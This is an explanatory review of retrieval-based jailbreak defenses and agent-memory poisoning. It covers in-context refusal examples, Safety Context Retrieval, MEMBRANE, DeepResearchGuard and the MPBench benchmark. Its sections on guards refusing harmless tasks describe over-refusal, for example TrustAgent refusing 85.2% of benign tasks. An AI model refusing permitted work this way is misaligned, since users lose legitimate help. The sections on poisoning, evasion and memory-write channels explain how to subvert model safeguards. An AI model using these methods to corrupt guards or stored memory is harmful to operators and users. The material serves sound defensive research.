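# Poisoning and Coverage Gaps in Retrieved Example Libraries Used to Defend Language Models

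## How a library of stored examples steers a model

Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, to refuse requests for help with serious harm. People keep finding wordings that get a model to comply anyway, and a prompt written for that purpose is called a jailbreak. One family of defenses changes the model's input but not the model. The operator stores example exchanges, typically a disguised harmful request followed by a refusal. For each new request, a search program finds the most similar exchanges and places them before the request in the prompt, and the model tends to follow their pattern.

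An example exchange used this way is called a demonstration, and the searchable store is a demonstration library. A defensive library is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, or to help a guard, which is a separate model or program that decides whether a request may reach the protected model. Many AI agents have a similar store, called an agent memory, where they keep records of past tasks to consult during later ones. Agent memories are searched in much the same way, but their purpose is to get tasks done, so findings about them only partly apply to defensive libraries.

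Example libraries are attractive because operators can fix gaps in them quickly. An operator who learns of a new jailbreak can add examples of it, and they take effect with the next request, without retraining. But because the defense relies on stored examples, anyone who can write to the library can change the model's behavior without modifying the model, and a jailbreak unlike any stored example may get past the defense.

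### Learning from examples in the prompt

A library of stored examples steers a model through in-context learning, in which the model adapts to examples in its prompt while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. Brown, Mann and colleagues studied this in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) using GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. If a prompt lists several English words with their French translations and then one more English word, the model supplies the French. In their experiments, a "few-shot" prompt held as many demonstrations as would fit, typically 10 to 100, while a "one-shot" prompt held one. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes the adaptation as happening entirely within one forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output. The examples therefore have no effect on a later prompt that omits them.

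The model produces its answer y to a request x one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, write the probability of the whole answer as a product:

p(y | C, x) = p(y₁ | C, x) · p(y₂ | C, x, y₁) · p(y₃ | C, x, y₁, y₂) · …

Here C is the string of demonstrations x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, and it appears in every factor. An example the operator wrote and one that somebody else slipped in enter the formula in the same way, so anyone who controls C has considerable influence over y.

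Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its examples or only recognizes one from its training. For refusals, recognition seems more likely. A safety-trained model can already refuse, so a refusal example probably triggers that behavior more than it teaches it. That would fit with how few examples the simplest defense of this kind needs.

### A fixed set of refusals

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced In-Context Defense in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. The developer gives a safety-trained model a few undisguised harmful requests and saves its refusals. The developer then places the same pairs of requests and refusals before every user request, whatever its topic, so the defense needs no library or search. The published one-shot example pairs a request for bomb-making instructions with a two-sentence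 apology and explanation.

One or two refusal examples reduced jailbreak success greatly in some tests and only slightly in others. On Vicuna, an open model with 7 billion parameters, a jailbreak that appends a suffix optimized on other models succeeded 60% of the time with no defense, 12% with one refusal example and 4% with two. Against PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request until a version works, the success rate fell from 20% to 2% on GPT-4 but only from 59% to 48% on Vicuna. When the attacker could optimize the suffix directly against Vicuna with the refusal examples in place, the attack still succeeded 75% of the time, down from 95%.

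Wei and colleagues also tested the reverse method, filling the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Ten of these examples raised the attack success rate on GPT-4 from 0% to 46%, and twenty raised it to 81%. When a Vicuna prompt contained two refusals and ten compliant answers, 56% of attacks succeeded, compared with 87% without the refusals. Examples can therefore strengthen or weaken a model's refusals, and the number of examples matters. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) describes a descendant of the defense that appends one fixed refusal to prompts that an attacker has packed with harmful examples.

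Later results are mixed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, reran In-Context Defense on six open models, using unsafe requests without a jailbreak. The acceptance rate for these requests fell on three models (from 18.1% to 13.0% on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example) and rose on the other three, with the largest rise on Mistral-7B, from 28% to 35%. One percentage point is only two or three prompts in this test, so several of the changes mean little, but the rise on Mistral-7B is hard to attribute to the small sample.

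The wording around the examples may explain part of the spread. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined three refusal examples with two kinds of safety instruction. On Qwen-7B-Chat under attack, adding the examples to an instruction that described a role ("You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant") raised the share of safe responses from 94.6% to 99.1%. Adding them to an instruction that described a task ("Your task is to provide…") lowered it from 96.5% to 82.9%. On the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B, the examples reduced safety with both instructions. The benefit under the role instruction is also less certain than the Qwen-7B-Chat result suggests, because the effect averaged over four test sets was slightly negative, with a spread several times its size.

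It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the refusals themselves. In the same experiments, three harmless exchanges about matters such as the capital of France raised Pangu-Embedded-7B from 94.9% to 99.2% safe under the role instruction, while three refusals raised it to 98.8%. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) found a similar effect in general-purpose agents that completed ordinary tasks before receiving a harmful one. Llama-3.1-8B behaved safely in 5.7% of cases when the harmful task came first and in 57.8% after twenty ordinary tasks, though the history contained nothing about safety. Wei and colleagues compared their refusals with no defense and with a written safety reminder, but not with neutral examples, so their figures cannot separate the effect of refusals from the effect of having any examples at all.

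### Choosing the examples by similarity

A more obvious limit of a fixed set is that it stays the same while attacks change. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, tested fixed refusal examples against Skeleton Key, a jailbreak that gets the model to treat the conversation as authorized research. The attack's average success rate across three models fell only from 53.4% to about 41%, and on one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, it rose. They therefore chose examples separately for each request.

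Researchers used this method of choosing examples for ordinary tasks, such as question answering, before they used it for defense. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3 either the 10 training examples closest to each test question or the 10 farthest away. It answered 46% of 100 questions exactly right with the close examples and 31% with the distant ones.

"Close" needs a definition. A trained encoder turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers (often thousands of them) built so that texts with similar content get nearby lists. The usual measure of nearness between two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity:

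cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of their lengths. For example, the two-number embeddings u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while changing v to (4, −3) gives 0. The value runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the directions of the two lists. Some systems rescale it. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a guard with a defensive store, maps it onto the range from 0 to 1, so a plain cosine of 0.6 becomes 0.8. Scores from different systems are therefore not directly comparable.

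The search computes this number for every entry, ranks the entries and returns the top k, a method called top-k retrieval. The survey *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024) describes encoding and ranking as the typical arrangement, often with an encoder that was not trained to choose demonstrations. Two features of this procedure matter for security. In its basic form, it has no minimum score, so it returns k entries even if none is relevant. It also measures resemblance between texts, which is only a proxy for usefulness to the model. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) criticizes similarity search in general on this ground, because examples that closely resemble the input often fail to influence the model's decision.

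### Safety Context Retrieval, step by step

Chen and colleagues built their defense, Safety Context Retrieval, from these parts.

1. **Filling the store.** They took 50,000 plainly worded harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public dataset, together with the matching refusals. Each pair is one entry.
2. **Adding a new attack.** Once somebody has identified a new jailbreak technique, the system samples a batch of harmful requests and applies the technique to each. It then stores each disguised version with a refusal. The refusal comes from a model that answered the *undisguised* request, because most safety-trained models refuse those reliably. The experiments used 100 entries per attack, and the designers expect tens to be enough.
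3. **Searching.** An encoder with 7 billion parameters, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, embeds the request side of every entry in advance. It embeds each incoming request in the same way and returns the nearest entries, four in the standard setting.
4. **Building the prompt.** An instruction to help "in a safe and ethical manner" comes first, followed by the retrieved exchanges under the labels Safe Example 1 to Safe Example 4. After them comes a line that repeats the instruction, and last the user's request.

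In a sample prompt from the paper's appendix, the incoming request hides a harmful question in a table that the model is supposed to complete. Both retrieved examples shown there open with nearly the same wording about completing a table, and both end in a refusal. They share the request's disguise. The defense needs this kind of match because the next attacker will probably keep the disguise and change the topic.

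In tests, this arrangement let fewer attacks through than a fixed set of refusals did. It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from the examples, because Chen and colleagues compared two, three and four retrieved examples but did not include the safety instruction alone in that comparison. Their instruction also begins "Your task is to provide", and Wang and colleagues found that refusal examples did damage with instructions of that form. Those examples were fixed and unrelated to the attack, so the result may not transfer, but it is a reason to test the wording. Searching for four examples also lengthened a run of MMLU, a test of exam questions, from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds. That increase is much larger than the "negligible" overhead claimed in the paper.

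The system does not check whether a request is harmful before it searches the library. A question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix goes through the same four steps, and since every entry ends in a refusal, four examples of refusals precede it in the model's input. Chen and colleagues argue that this matters little and report nearly unchanged average scores on programming problems, school mathematics and exam questions. But those tests contain few questions that sound dangerous, which are the ones that lie near the stored attacks.

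Other designers store harmless examples as well. *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents* (2025) pairs defensive examples with benign ones so that an agent is less likely to mistake harmless content for an attack. Choi and colleagues argue that stores holding only attacks or refusal rules push a guard toward blocking innocent requests. In their comparison, two such guards refused between 28% and 53% of harmless agent tasks, which supports the argument, but RAD, another guard with a one-sided store, refused only 3% to 4% of harmless chat prompts. A refusal-only library therefore risks over-refusal, and the size of that risk has to be measured for each system.

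### Four ways to fail

A store with five entries is enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose a user asks the model to complete a table that hides a harmful question, and the search, with k = 3, produces these invented scores.

| Entry | Stored request | Stored response | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harmful question hidden in a table | Refusal | 0.86 |
| B | Harmful question hidden in program code | Refusal | 0.81 |
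| C | Harmful question hidden in a story | Refusal | 0.78 |
| D | Plain harmful question, same topic as the new request | Refusal | 0.55 |
| E | Plain harmful question, different topic | Refusal | 0.40 |

The prompt then consists of the safety instruction, entries A, B and C with their refusals, and the new request. D and E stay in the store. Entries are chosen by rank, so the wide gap between 0.78 and 0.55 makes no difference. C would still have been included if it had scored 0.56.

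**Poisoning** means planting or altering entries to change the model's later behavior. If an attacker adds an entry F, with similarity 0.84, in which the model complies, the search returns A, F and B instead of A, B and C. The model then gets two refusals and one example of compliance. Three planted entries above 0.86 would leave it with no refusals. Altering an entry can be even harder to notice. In a system that embeds only the request, as Safety Context Retrieval does, rewriting the response in B leaves its score at 0.81. An attacker can also attach refusals to innocent requests, so that the defense turns away legitimate users.

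A **stale entry** can arise without an attacker. It was correct when written but no longer fits the policy, the model or the attacks. Suppose the operator decides to allow a class of security questions that entry A refuses. Entry A still scores 0.86 and still goes into the prompt, because the similarity score doesn't measure an entry's age or whether it is still correct.

In **evasion**, the attacker leaves the store intact and changes the request. A rewording that keeps the harmful question but changes its embedding might lower the similarity scores of A, B and C to 0.38, 0.35 and 0.33, while leaving those of D and E unchanged. The search would then return D, E and A. It has to return at least one of the three useful entries because the store holds only five, but with 50,000 entries it might return none. The prompt still looks normal and contains three refusals, but most are the wrong ones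 for this request.

A **coverage gap** is a kind of attack for which the library holds no example that is both retrieved and effective. The simplest case is a new disguise that nobody has added to the library yet. The search still returns three entries, as it always does. There can also be a gap when a retrieved entry scores 0.86 for similarity but doesn't change the model's answer, so a high score doesn't prove coverage. This is the weakness of similarity search described above.

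Evasion and a coverage gap can look identical, since both can produce a harmful answer and a set of poorly matched examples. An operator can tell them apart by adding the best available entry to the prompt by hand. If the model then refuses, the library contained a suitable entry but the search failed to retrieve it, so the encoder or the ranking needs repair. If the model still complies, someone has to write a new entry. The two categories also overlap over time, because an entry that goes stale when attackers change their wording leaves a coverage gap.

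### Measuring the damage

Two rates and one combined score recur in this research. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that achieve their aim. The false refusal rate (FRR) is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. Either is easy to bring to zero alone, by refusing everything or by refusing nothing, so Choi and colleagues combine them in an F1 score, the harmonic mean of 1 − ASR and 1 − FRR:

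F1 = 2 (1 − ASR)(1 − FRR) / [(1 − ASR) + (1 − FRR)]

In their results, TrustAgent, a defense that gives an agent written safety rules, let through only 4.0% of PAIR attacks but refused 85.2% of harmless tasks. The ordinary average of the shares it handled correctly, 0.960 and 0.148, is 0.55. The harmonic mean is 2 × 0.960 × 0.148 / 1.108, or 0.26, which is much closer to the worse share. But the harmonic mean treats both kinds of error equally. RAD, with an ASR of 36.9% and an FRR of 3.8% against PAIR on chat requests, scores 0.76, and a guard with those rates swapped would too, though hardly any operator would consider the two interchangeable. Where most traffic is harmless, the FRR affects far more people.

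The success rate also means different things in different studies. Wei and colleagues searched each response for phrases typical of a refusal, had a judge model check it for harmful content, and settled disagreements by hand. Chen and colleagues used only a judge model. Choi and colleagues count an attack on an agent as successful if the agent does not refuse, even if it then fails at the task. Zhang and colleagues count partial refusals of harmless requests as over-refusals, which gives a higher over-refusal rate than counting only full refusals. The difference between a 20% success rate in one paper and a 10% rate in another may therefore be due entirely to how the responses were judged.

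## What system designs and field reports show about who can write

In the five-entry example, an attacker added an entry in which the model complies. Whether anyone could do that to a real library depends on its write paths, the routes by which content enters it. Some defensive libraries change only when a developer edits them. Others add entries from the requests they screen, so a person without access to the database can still influence what it contains.

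### What the designs store

Safety Context Retrieval stores whole exchanges, while *RePD* (Wang, Liu and Xiao, 2024) stores only jailbreak templates. A template is the wrapping an attacker puts around a harmful question, such as a role-play story or an encoding. For each request, the system finds the most similar template, fills it with a random question from a second list and shows the model how to separate the two. The model must then restate the user's real question before it answers. The example only demonstrates how to extract the question, so the refusal has to come from the model's own training.

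Other designs store records of earlier work. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) checks another agent's actions against rules, such as one that bars a hospital's administrative staff from seeing diagnoses. Each of its entries holds the agent's input and log from an earlier case, a plan for checking them and the code that did the checking. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) rates records of what agents have done, and its entries contain written reasoning about earlier records. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepResearchGuard, which is designed for agents that search the web and write reports. It stores its own earlier verdicts.

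Each entry in MEMBRANE, the guard introduced earlier, pairs a condition for blocking a request with a condition for permitting a harmless request that looks similar. In Choi and colleagues' example, an entry on persuasive requests about weapons blocks fictional or research framings that ask for operational detail and permits brainstorming about defensive safety protocols.

| System | What an entry holds | Who or what writes it | When | Check before storage |
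|---|---|---|---|---|
| RePD | Jailbreak template | Developer | Before use | Developer's selection |
| AgentAuditor | Record of agent behavior, safety label, reasoning | Model writes the reasoning; the label comes with the data | When the memory is built | Only representative records enter |
| GuardAgent | Agent's input and log, checking plan, code | Developer by hand; the system archives past cases | At setup and during use | None described for archived cases |
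| MEMBRANE | Conditions for blocking and for permitting | Two model components, a planner and a writer | After a judged interaction | Fixed rules on format, duplicates and capacity |
| DeepResearchGuard | Earlier content, verdict and confidence | The guard, or a person when confidence is low | After each evaluation | Confidence threshold |

### Write paths in order of trust

These routes differ in how much an outsider can influence them. The sources, roughly from most to least trusted, are developers, human reviewers, automated judges, user feedback, the guard's own past verdicts and tool outputs.

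RePD has only the first route. Attackers wrote its templates, but a developer chose them, and nothing a user types can change the collection. In 2024 it beat three simpler defenses. On Vicuna-1.5-7B, 26% of attacks succeeded against RePD and 41% against the best of the three, which paraphrases each request. On Llama-2-70B the rates were 4% and 8%. A variant that uses one model to extract the question and another to answer it cut RePD's rates to 6% on Vicuna and 1% on Llama, but took about twice as long.

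The contribution of the stored templates is less certain. Wang, Liu and Xiao tested the unwrapping instruction with and without the retrieved example on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. Their table gives attack success rates of 12% with the example and 34% without it, while their text gives 31% and 54%. Both sets of figures favor retrieval, but the size of the benefit is unclear.

RePD's closed library did not protect it from attackers who knew how the defense worked. When they optimized their prompts against it, 76% of attacks succeeded on Vicuna-1.5-7B and 42% on Llama-2-70B, without altering the library. Replacing words in the defense's instructions with random synonyms at every request reduced these rates to 6% and 4%. These results come from old models and from attack programs run mostly at their default settings, and an attacker might do better by optimizing against many random wordings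 at once.

GuardAgent's memory also starts with examples that a developer writes by hand. Xiang and colleagues began with one for the hospital test and three for a test with a web-browsing agent, and the operator can add more by hand. The search ranks entries by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The memory began with exactly as many examples as the system retrieves, so the search at first returned all of them. A single bad example would then be in every prompt, but a developer could also read the whole store in a few minutes.

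AgentAuditor partly uses the next route, a human reviewer. A model first notes the scenario, the type of risk and the agent's behavior in each record. A clustering program groups similar records, aiming for about one group per ten records, and picks the most central record of each group. The model then receives that record with its correct safety label and writes the reasoning that leads to the label. People assigned the labels to all 2,293 records in the benchmark that Luo and colleagues built.

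A person vouches for the label, and a model writes the argument for it. This works well when the labels are right. With one Gemini model, the system correctly judged 96.1% of the records in an existing benchmark. If a label were wrong, the model would write a fluent justification for it, and a later reader might be less suspicious of the entry than of a wrong label alone.

### When a model does the judging

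MEMBRANE replaces the human reviewer with an automated judge. Learning starts from a pair of requests, one harmful and one harmless, and a verdict on whether the guard let the harmful one through, refused the harmless one or got both right. The planner uses this verdict and the entries already retrieved to choose whether to create, update or delete an entry, or do nothing. The writer composes the text. Then a program that uses no language model rejects entries that have the wrong format, nearly duplicate an existing one or would take the store past 200 entries.

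During live operation in the experiments, a reviewer model from a different family than the guard supplied the verdicts. Choi and colleagues report that using the true labels instead changed the final F1 score by at most 1.6 points per attack on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. This suggests that the reviewer's ordinary mistakes had little effect, but it doesn't show how the reviewer would perform against someone trying to fool it. The harmless half of each pair came from prepared data, so a deployed system would need a way to produce a harmless example for each attack it met.

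Separating the writer from the validator is still useful. The search ranks entries by similarity multiplied by an authority weight, which the writer cannot set, so a manipulated writer cannot promote its own entries. For example, an entry with similarity 0.9 and weight 0.1 scores 0.09 and ranks below an ordinary entry with similarity 0.5 and weight 1, which scores 0.5.

Choi and colleagues conclude that hostile feedback cannot corrupt the store through the writer alone, and that lasting damage would take many coherent fabricated interactions. The first claim seems too strong. The rules named in the paper concern an entry's form, so a false condition in the right format satisfies them. New entries also take effect without a trial period. The duplicate rule could protect a false entry, since a correct one with similar wording might count as a near-copy, and the planner would have to update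 or delete the old entry instead. Somebody who can write directly to the database bypasses the writer and the validator, and the entry gets full weight unless the operator tracks provenance, the record of who or what wrote it. The poisoning test in a later section covers both hostile feedback and direct writes.

After retrieval, a relevance critic, also a language model, rates each entry as applicable, possibly applicable or not applicable, and the system normally drops the last group. But if the critic finds nothing that clearly applies, the guard still receives some of the top-ranked entries. So a poor match can still reach the guard, though the critic makes this less likely.

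### Verdicts that become precedents

DeepResearchGuard combines user feedback with the guard's own verdicts. It screens the user's request, the research plan, the web sources and the finished report. At each stage it looks up earlier cases above a minimum similarity, a cutoff that basic top-k retrieval lacks, and puts their labels and confidence scores into the guard's prompt. The guard then gives a category, a severity and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the confidence is below a threshold, the system asks a person to accept the verdict, change it, or mark the content as safe or unsafe. The system stores the final label in long-term memory.

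Huang and colleagues call this person a "human reviewer" in one place and the "user" in another, and the difference matters for the security of the store. A reviewer employed by the operator has no stake in the answer, but a user who marks a request as safe is vouching for text they wrote, and the system saves the result as a precedent. If several users share the memory, one person's answer could affect how the guard handles everyone else's requests.

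Verdicts skip human review when the guard's confidence clears a threshold, which is 0.5 in ordinary cases and rises to 0.7 or 0.8 after warning signs, such as a severe finding at the previous stage. If the guard wrongly rates a disguised request as safe with a confidence of 0.9, nobody reviews the verdict, even after warning signs. When a similar request arrives, the search can return the mistaken verdict, and the prompt instructs the guard to "remain consistent with prior decisions". An attacker could reword a request until it passed and then send more of the same kind.

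Such mistakes would not be rare. At the request stage, the guard missed between 33% and 45% of the inputs it should have flagged, depending on the underlying model, though some of those misses presumably had low confidence and would go to a person. With o4-mini, adding the guard still raised the share of successful defenses from 32.4% to 53.7% and cut wrongful refusals from 13.7% to 6.5%. Huang and colleagues tested the contribution of each stage but not of the memory, so these figures don't show whether the stored precedents helped or how often one error led to another.

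GuardAgent's archive of past cases includes whatever inputs users sent to the protected agent, and the description of this memory mentions no check on new cases. An outsider could therefore choose the text that later searches match against, but not the checking plan or the code, which the guard's own model writes.

Tool output is the least trusted source because anyone who publishes a web page or sends an email may have written it. *AGrail* (2025) describes a guard that combines off-the-shelf models with a memory, which, according to Choi and colleagues, updates from records of the agent's tool use. DeepResearchGuard also stores the web sources it has assessed. It detected only 11% to 35% of malicious sources, depending on the model and the counting method, so hostile pages could plausibly enter the store with a favorable assessment.

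### How an outsider causes a write

The most detailed account of such indirect writes concerns agent memory rather than defensive libraries. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can only place text where the agent will come across it, in a web page, document, email or tool result. The attacker cannot read or edit the memory, change the agent's instructions, pose as the user or see which model is running. They identify four channels through which such text becomes a stored entry.

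1. An explicit instruction. The agent reads text that tells it to save something, and it saves exactly that.
2. A standing policy. The agent's instructions tell it to keep useful information, and the model judges what qualifies.
3. Compaction. When the conversation grows too long or the session ends, the model condenses it and stores the summary.
4. Experience turned into procedure. After finishing a task, the agent writes up the steps as a reusable skill.

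Only the first channel requires text that looks like a command. In the other three, the model selects what to write, so the attacker's text can look like an ordinary fact or a routine step.

Dash and colleagues trace these channels to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which doesn't reliably separate instructions from data and loses track of which source a statement came from. Two are in the prompts, which give vague rules about what to save and ask for summaries without distinguishing trusted sources from untrusted ones. The other five are in the architecture. The system doesn't check what the agent decides to write before storing it, puts all sources in one context, and stores skills without inspecting them. Outside text counts toward the length limit that triggers compaction, so an outsider can influence when compaction happens. An agent that refines its skills also treats each error-free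 run as confirmation, which can entrench a planted step.

MEMBRANE's validator and weights address the first architectural weakness, at least for badly formed entries. DeepResearchGuard has something like the last weakness, because it uses earlier verdicts to reach later ones.

### What MPBench measured

To test the channels, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attacks in six classes and 2,997 harmless cases. Each attack takes two sessions. In the first, the agent does an ordinary task that involves the attacker's text, and a judge model then checks the memory for the planted instruction or a paraphrase of it. The study's attack success rate is the share of attacks that produce such a write, whether or not any harm follows. In the second session, the user asks a related question, and the judge checks whether the answer or action reflects the planted entry. The retrieval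 success rate is the share of written attacks for which it does.

The agents were OpenClaw and HERMES, two general-purpose agents with public code, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B with default memory settings.

| Aim of the planted text | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: then used | HERMES: written | HERMES: then used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command the agent to save something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
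| Same, but only after a certain user reply | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Seem important through repetition | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Pass as a useful fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| Pass as a record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Become part of a reusable skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

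Multiplying the two rates for each class gives the chance that an attack both enters the memory and later changes behavior. Averaged over the classes, that chance is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES, a much wider gap than in either rate alone.

Dash and colleagues attribute this to how freely each agent writes and reads memory. HERMES has a more permissive saving policy than OpenClaw and compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. It loads that memory into its instructions at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw consults its memory only when the model calls a search tool. They conclude that agents that write and retrieve more freely are "proportionally easier to poison".

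The direction of the relationship is convincing, since an agent that never wrote anything could not be poisoned this way. But comparing two agents cannot show that the relationship is proportional, because they differ in several respects and no experiment changed the saving policy or the loading rule while holding the rest fixed. The study also used a single model. In the email, Slack and web-browsing cases, the hostile text arrived in a labeled block that the agent had instructions to distrust, rather than through a real tool call, so the rates in actual use could be higher or lower.

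Existing detectors missed many poisoning attempts. Dash and colleagues tested four defenses against prompt injection, the practice of hiding commands in text that a model will read. The best, PromptArmor, caught 67.7% of the poisoning attempts and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless cases. It caught 84.4% of attacks with recognizable signals, such as commands, but only 42.5% of those that resembled ordinary content. A filter on incoming text has little basis for flagging text whose only fault is that it is false. Adapting PromptArmor to memory poisoning lowered its overall detection rate to 61.6%.

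### What carries over to defensive libraries

The attack class most similar to a poisoned demonstration is the false record of a past success, in which the attacker imitates the format of a stored example and hopes the agent will copy the behavior. Such records entered OpenClaw's memory in about a third of attempts and HERMES's in nearly three quarters. Those rates don't apply directly to RePD or MEMBRANE, because a store like RePD's has no way for such a record to enter, and MEMBRANE accepts only entries that its own writer has composed in a fixed format.

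In other respects a defensive library may be more exposed. Dash and colleagues exclude attackers who are themselves users, and also memories that several users share. A guard normally faces both conditions, because the people it has to stop are users, who can send it text directly, and one library will often serve everybody. The guard also retrieves entries automatically, without waiting for a model to call a search tool, so its retrieval is more like HERMES's than OpenClaw's. But a planted entry has to outrank the legitimate ones for each new request, while HERMES loads its memory whatever the user asks.

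Field reports so far also concern agent memory. Dash and colleagues cite three that they describe as real-world incidents: a security researcher's 2025 account of manipulating the memory of Google's Gemini, a 2025 report by Palo Alto Networks on Amazon Bedrock, and a 2026 report by Microsoft's security team on the manipulation of AI memory for profit. The title of the first, "Hacking Gemini's memory with prompt injection and delayed tool invocation", suggests a demonstration of a technique, so "incident" may overstate it. None of the three reports concerns a defensive library.

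That is weak evidence that defensive libraries are safe. An assistant with a poisoned memory may recommend the wrong product or contact a strange address, and its user may notice. When a poisoned guard lets a harmful request through, the only user who sees the failure is the one who wanted the answer, and the result looks like any other successful jailbreak to the operator.

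## What formal analysis says about influence and coverage

An attacker who can write to a library still has to add entries that change an answer. Mathematical work addresses how much influence one entry can have and how many entries a library needs. The supporting experiments used image classifiers, factual questions, sentiment labels and arithmetic, not defensive libraries or agent memories, so applying the results to refusals requires further inference.

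### Examples as weighted votes

One account of in-context learning treats the model's answer as an average of the examples' answers, with similar examples counting for more. Statisticians call this kernel regression. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, wrote it as

ŷ = Σᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Here x is the new request, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the request and answer of example i. The kernel K is a function that is large when two inputs are similar. If yᵢ is 1 for a refusal and 0 for compliance, ŷ is the share of the total weight given to examples that refuse.

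The nearest examples get the most weight, and the shape of K determines how much more they get than the others. Attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from earlier parts of its input, has the same form. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) explains that attention uses the exponential kernel K = exp(q·k/√d), where q and k are lists of d numbers that the network computes for the current position and an earlier one. With an exponential kernel, a small rise in similarity multiplies the weight. The table below applies K = exp(similarity / 0.05), a sharpness chosen for illustration, to entries A, B and C of the five-entry example.

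| Retrieved entries | Weight of each | Weight behind refusing |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.86), B (0.81), C (0.78), all refusals | 64%, 23%, 13% | 100% |
| A, B and a planted compliant entry at 0.84 | 49%, 18%, 33% | 67% |
| A, B and a planted compliant entry at 0.90 | 28%, 10%, 62% | 38% |

In the last row, one planted entry outweighs two refusals. A flatter kernel would prevent this. For example, if the weights were proportional to similarity, A, B and C would get 35%, 33% and 32%.

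Han and colleagues proved that ideal Bayesian prediction approaches the formula as the number of examples grows, provided the training text came from a mixture of hidden Markov models, a type of random process. Some error remains however many examples there are, and it is larger for tasks unlike the training text. The theorem therefore guarantees little for a prompt with four examples, and most of the evidence comes from experiments. The researchers averaged the example labels using the weights of each of the 448 attention heads (the parallel units that compute attention) in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On movie reviews, the best head's average matched the model's answer 89.2% of the time. So some parts of the network hold the information that the formula needs, though the model might reach its answer in another way.

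The kernel inside the model also differs from the similarity a search program computes. When Han and colleagues used two ordinary sentence encoders as the kernel, the formula classified the movie reviews correctly 50% and 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. The best attention head reached 79%. Presumably the encoders grouped reviews by subject and the head grouped them by opinion. To influence the output, a planted entry therefore has to rank high in the search and also receive a large weight from the model's kernel.

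The formula gives the same result for any order of the examples, but real models are sensitive to order. It also predicts that wrong answers in the examples will produce wrong answers from the model, but often they don't. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that models keep up to 95% of the benefit of examples when given only the inputs or only the set of possible labels, in the right format.

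*Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) found that this tolerance of wrong labels depends on how close the examples are to the test input. Random labels did little harm to GPT-J when the examples were chosen at random, but much more when they were the test input's nearest neighbors. When the researchers included an example identical to the test input but with a wrong label, GPT-J repeated that label 73.9% of the time, and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, repeated it 81.7% of the time. They call this the copying effect. It suggests that the weighted average describes a model best when the examples are very close to the request, as those retrieved from a defensive library are meant to be. But these were older models without safety training, and they were labeling product reviews.

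*Contrast Matters* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned with similar examples in their prompts copied labels blindly more often than models fine-tuned with a contrasting mixture. The same planted entry could therefore affect two models differently, depending on how they were fine-tuned.

### How many planted entries a majority can absorb

Suppose a defense retrieves five entries, gives each one equal vote, and follows the majority. Without an attack, all five vote to refuse. An attacker then plants p compliant entries that rank above them. Since the search still returns only five entries, the planted ones push out p refusals, which leaves 5 − p votes to refuse and p to comply. Refusal wins as long as 5 − p > p, so two planted entries leave a three-to-two majority for refusal, and three reverse it.

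Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, proved the general rule for nearest-neighbor classifiers, which label an input by the majority among its k closest stored examples. If the leading label has s₁ votes and the runner-up s₂, no attack on at most

⌈(s₁ − s₂) / 2⌉ − 1

stored examples can change the result. (The brackets mean rounding up. When the tie-breaking rule favors the leading label, the difference in votes increases by one.) The rule covers added, altered and deleted examples, because each can at worst take one vote from the leader and give one to the runner-up. Such a guarantee is called a certificate. It holds against every attack within the stated limit, including ones that nobody has thought of.

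The size of the store does not appear in the formula. In a store of 50,000 entries, the three that reverse the vote are 0.006% of the total, and doubling the store would only halve that percentage. A larger store can still help indirectly, because planted entries have to beat closer competitors. Three entries placed near one kind of request also won't be retrieved for distant ones.

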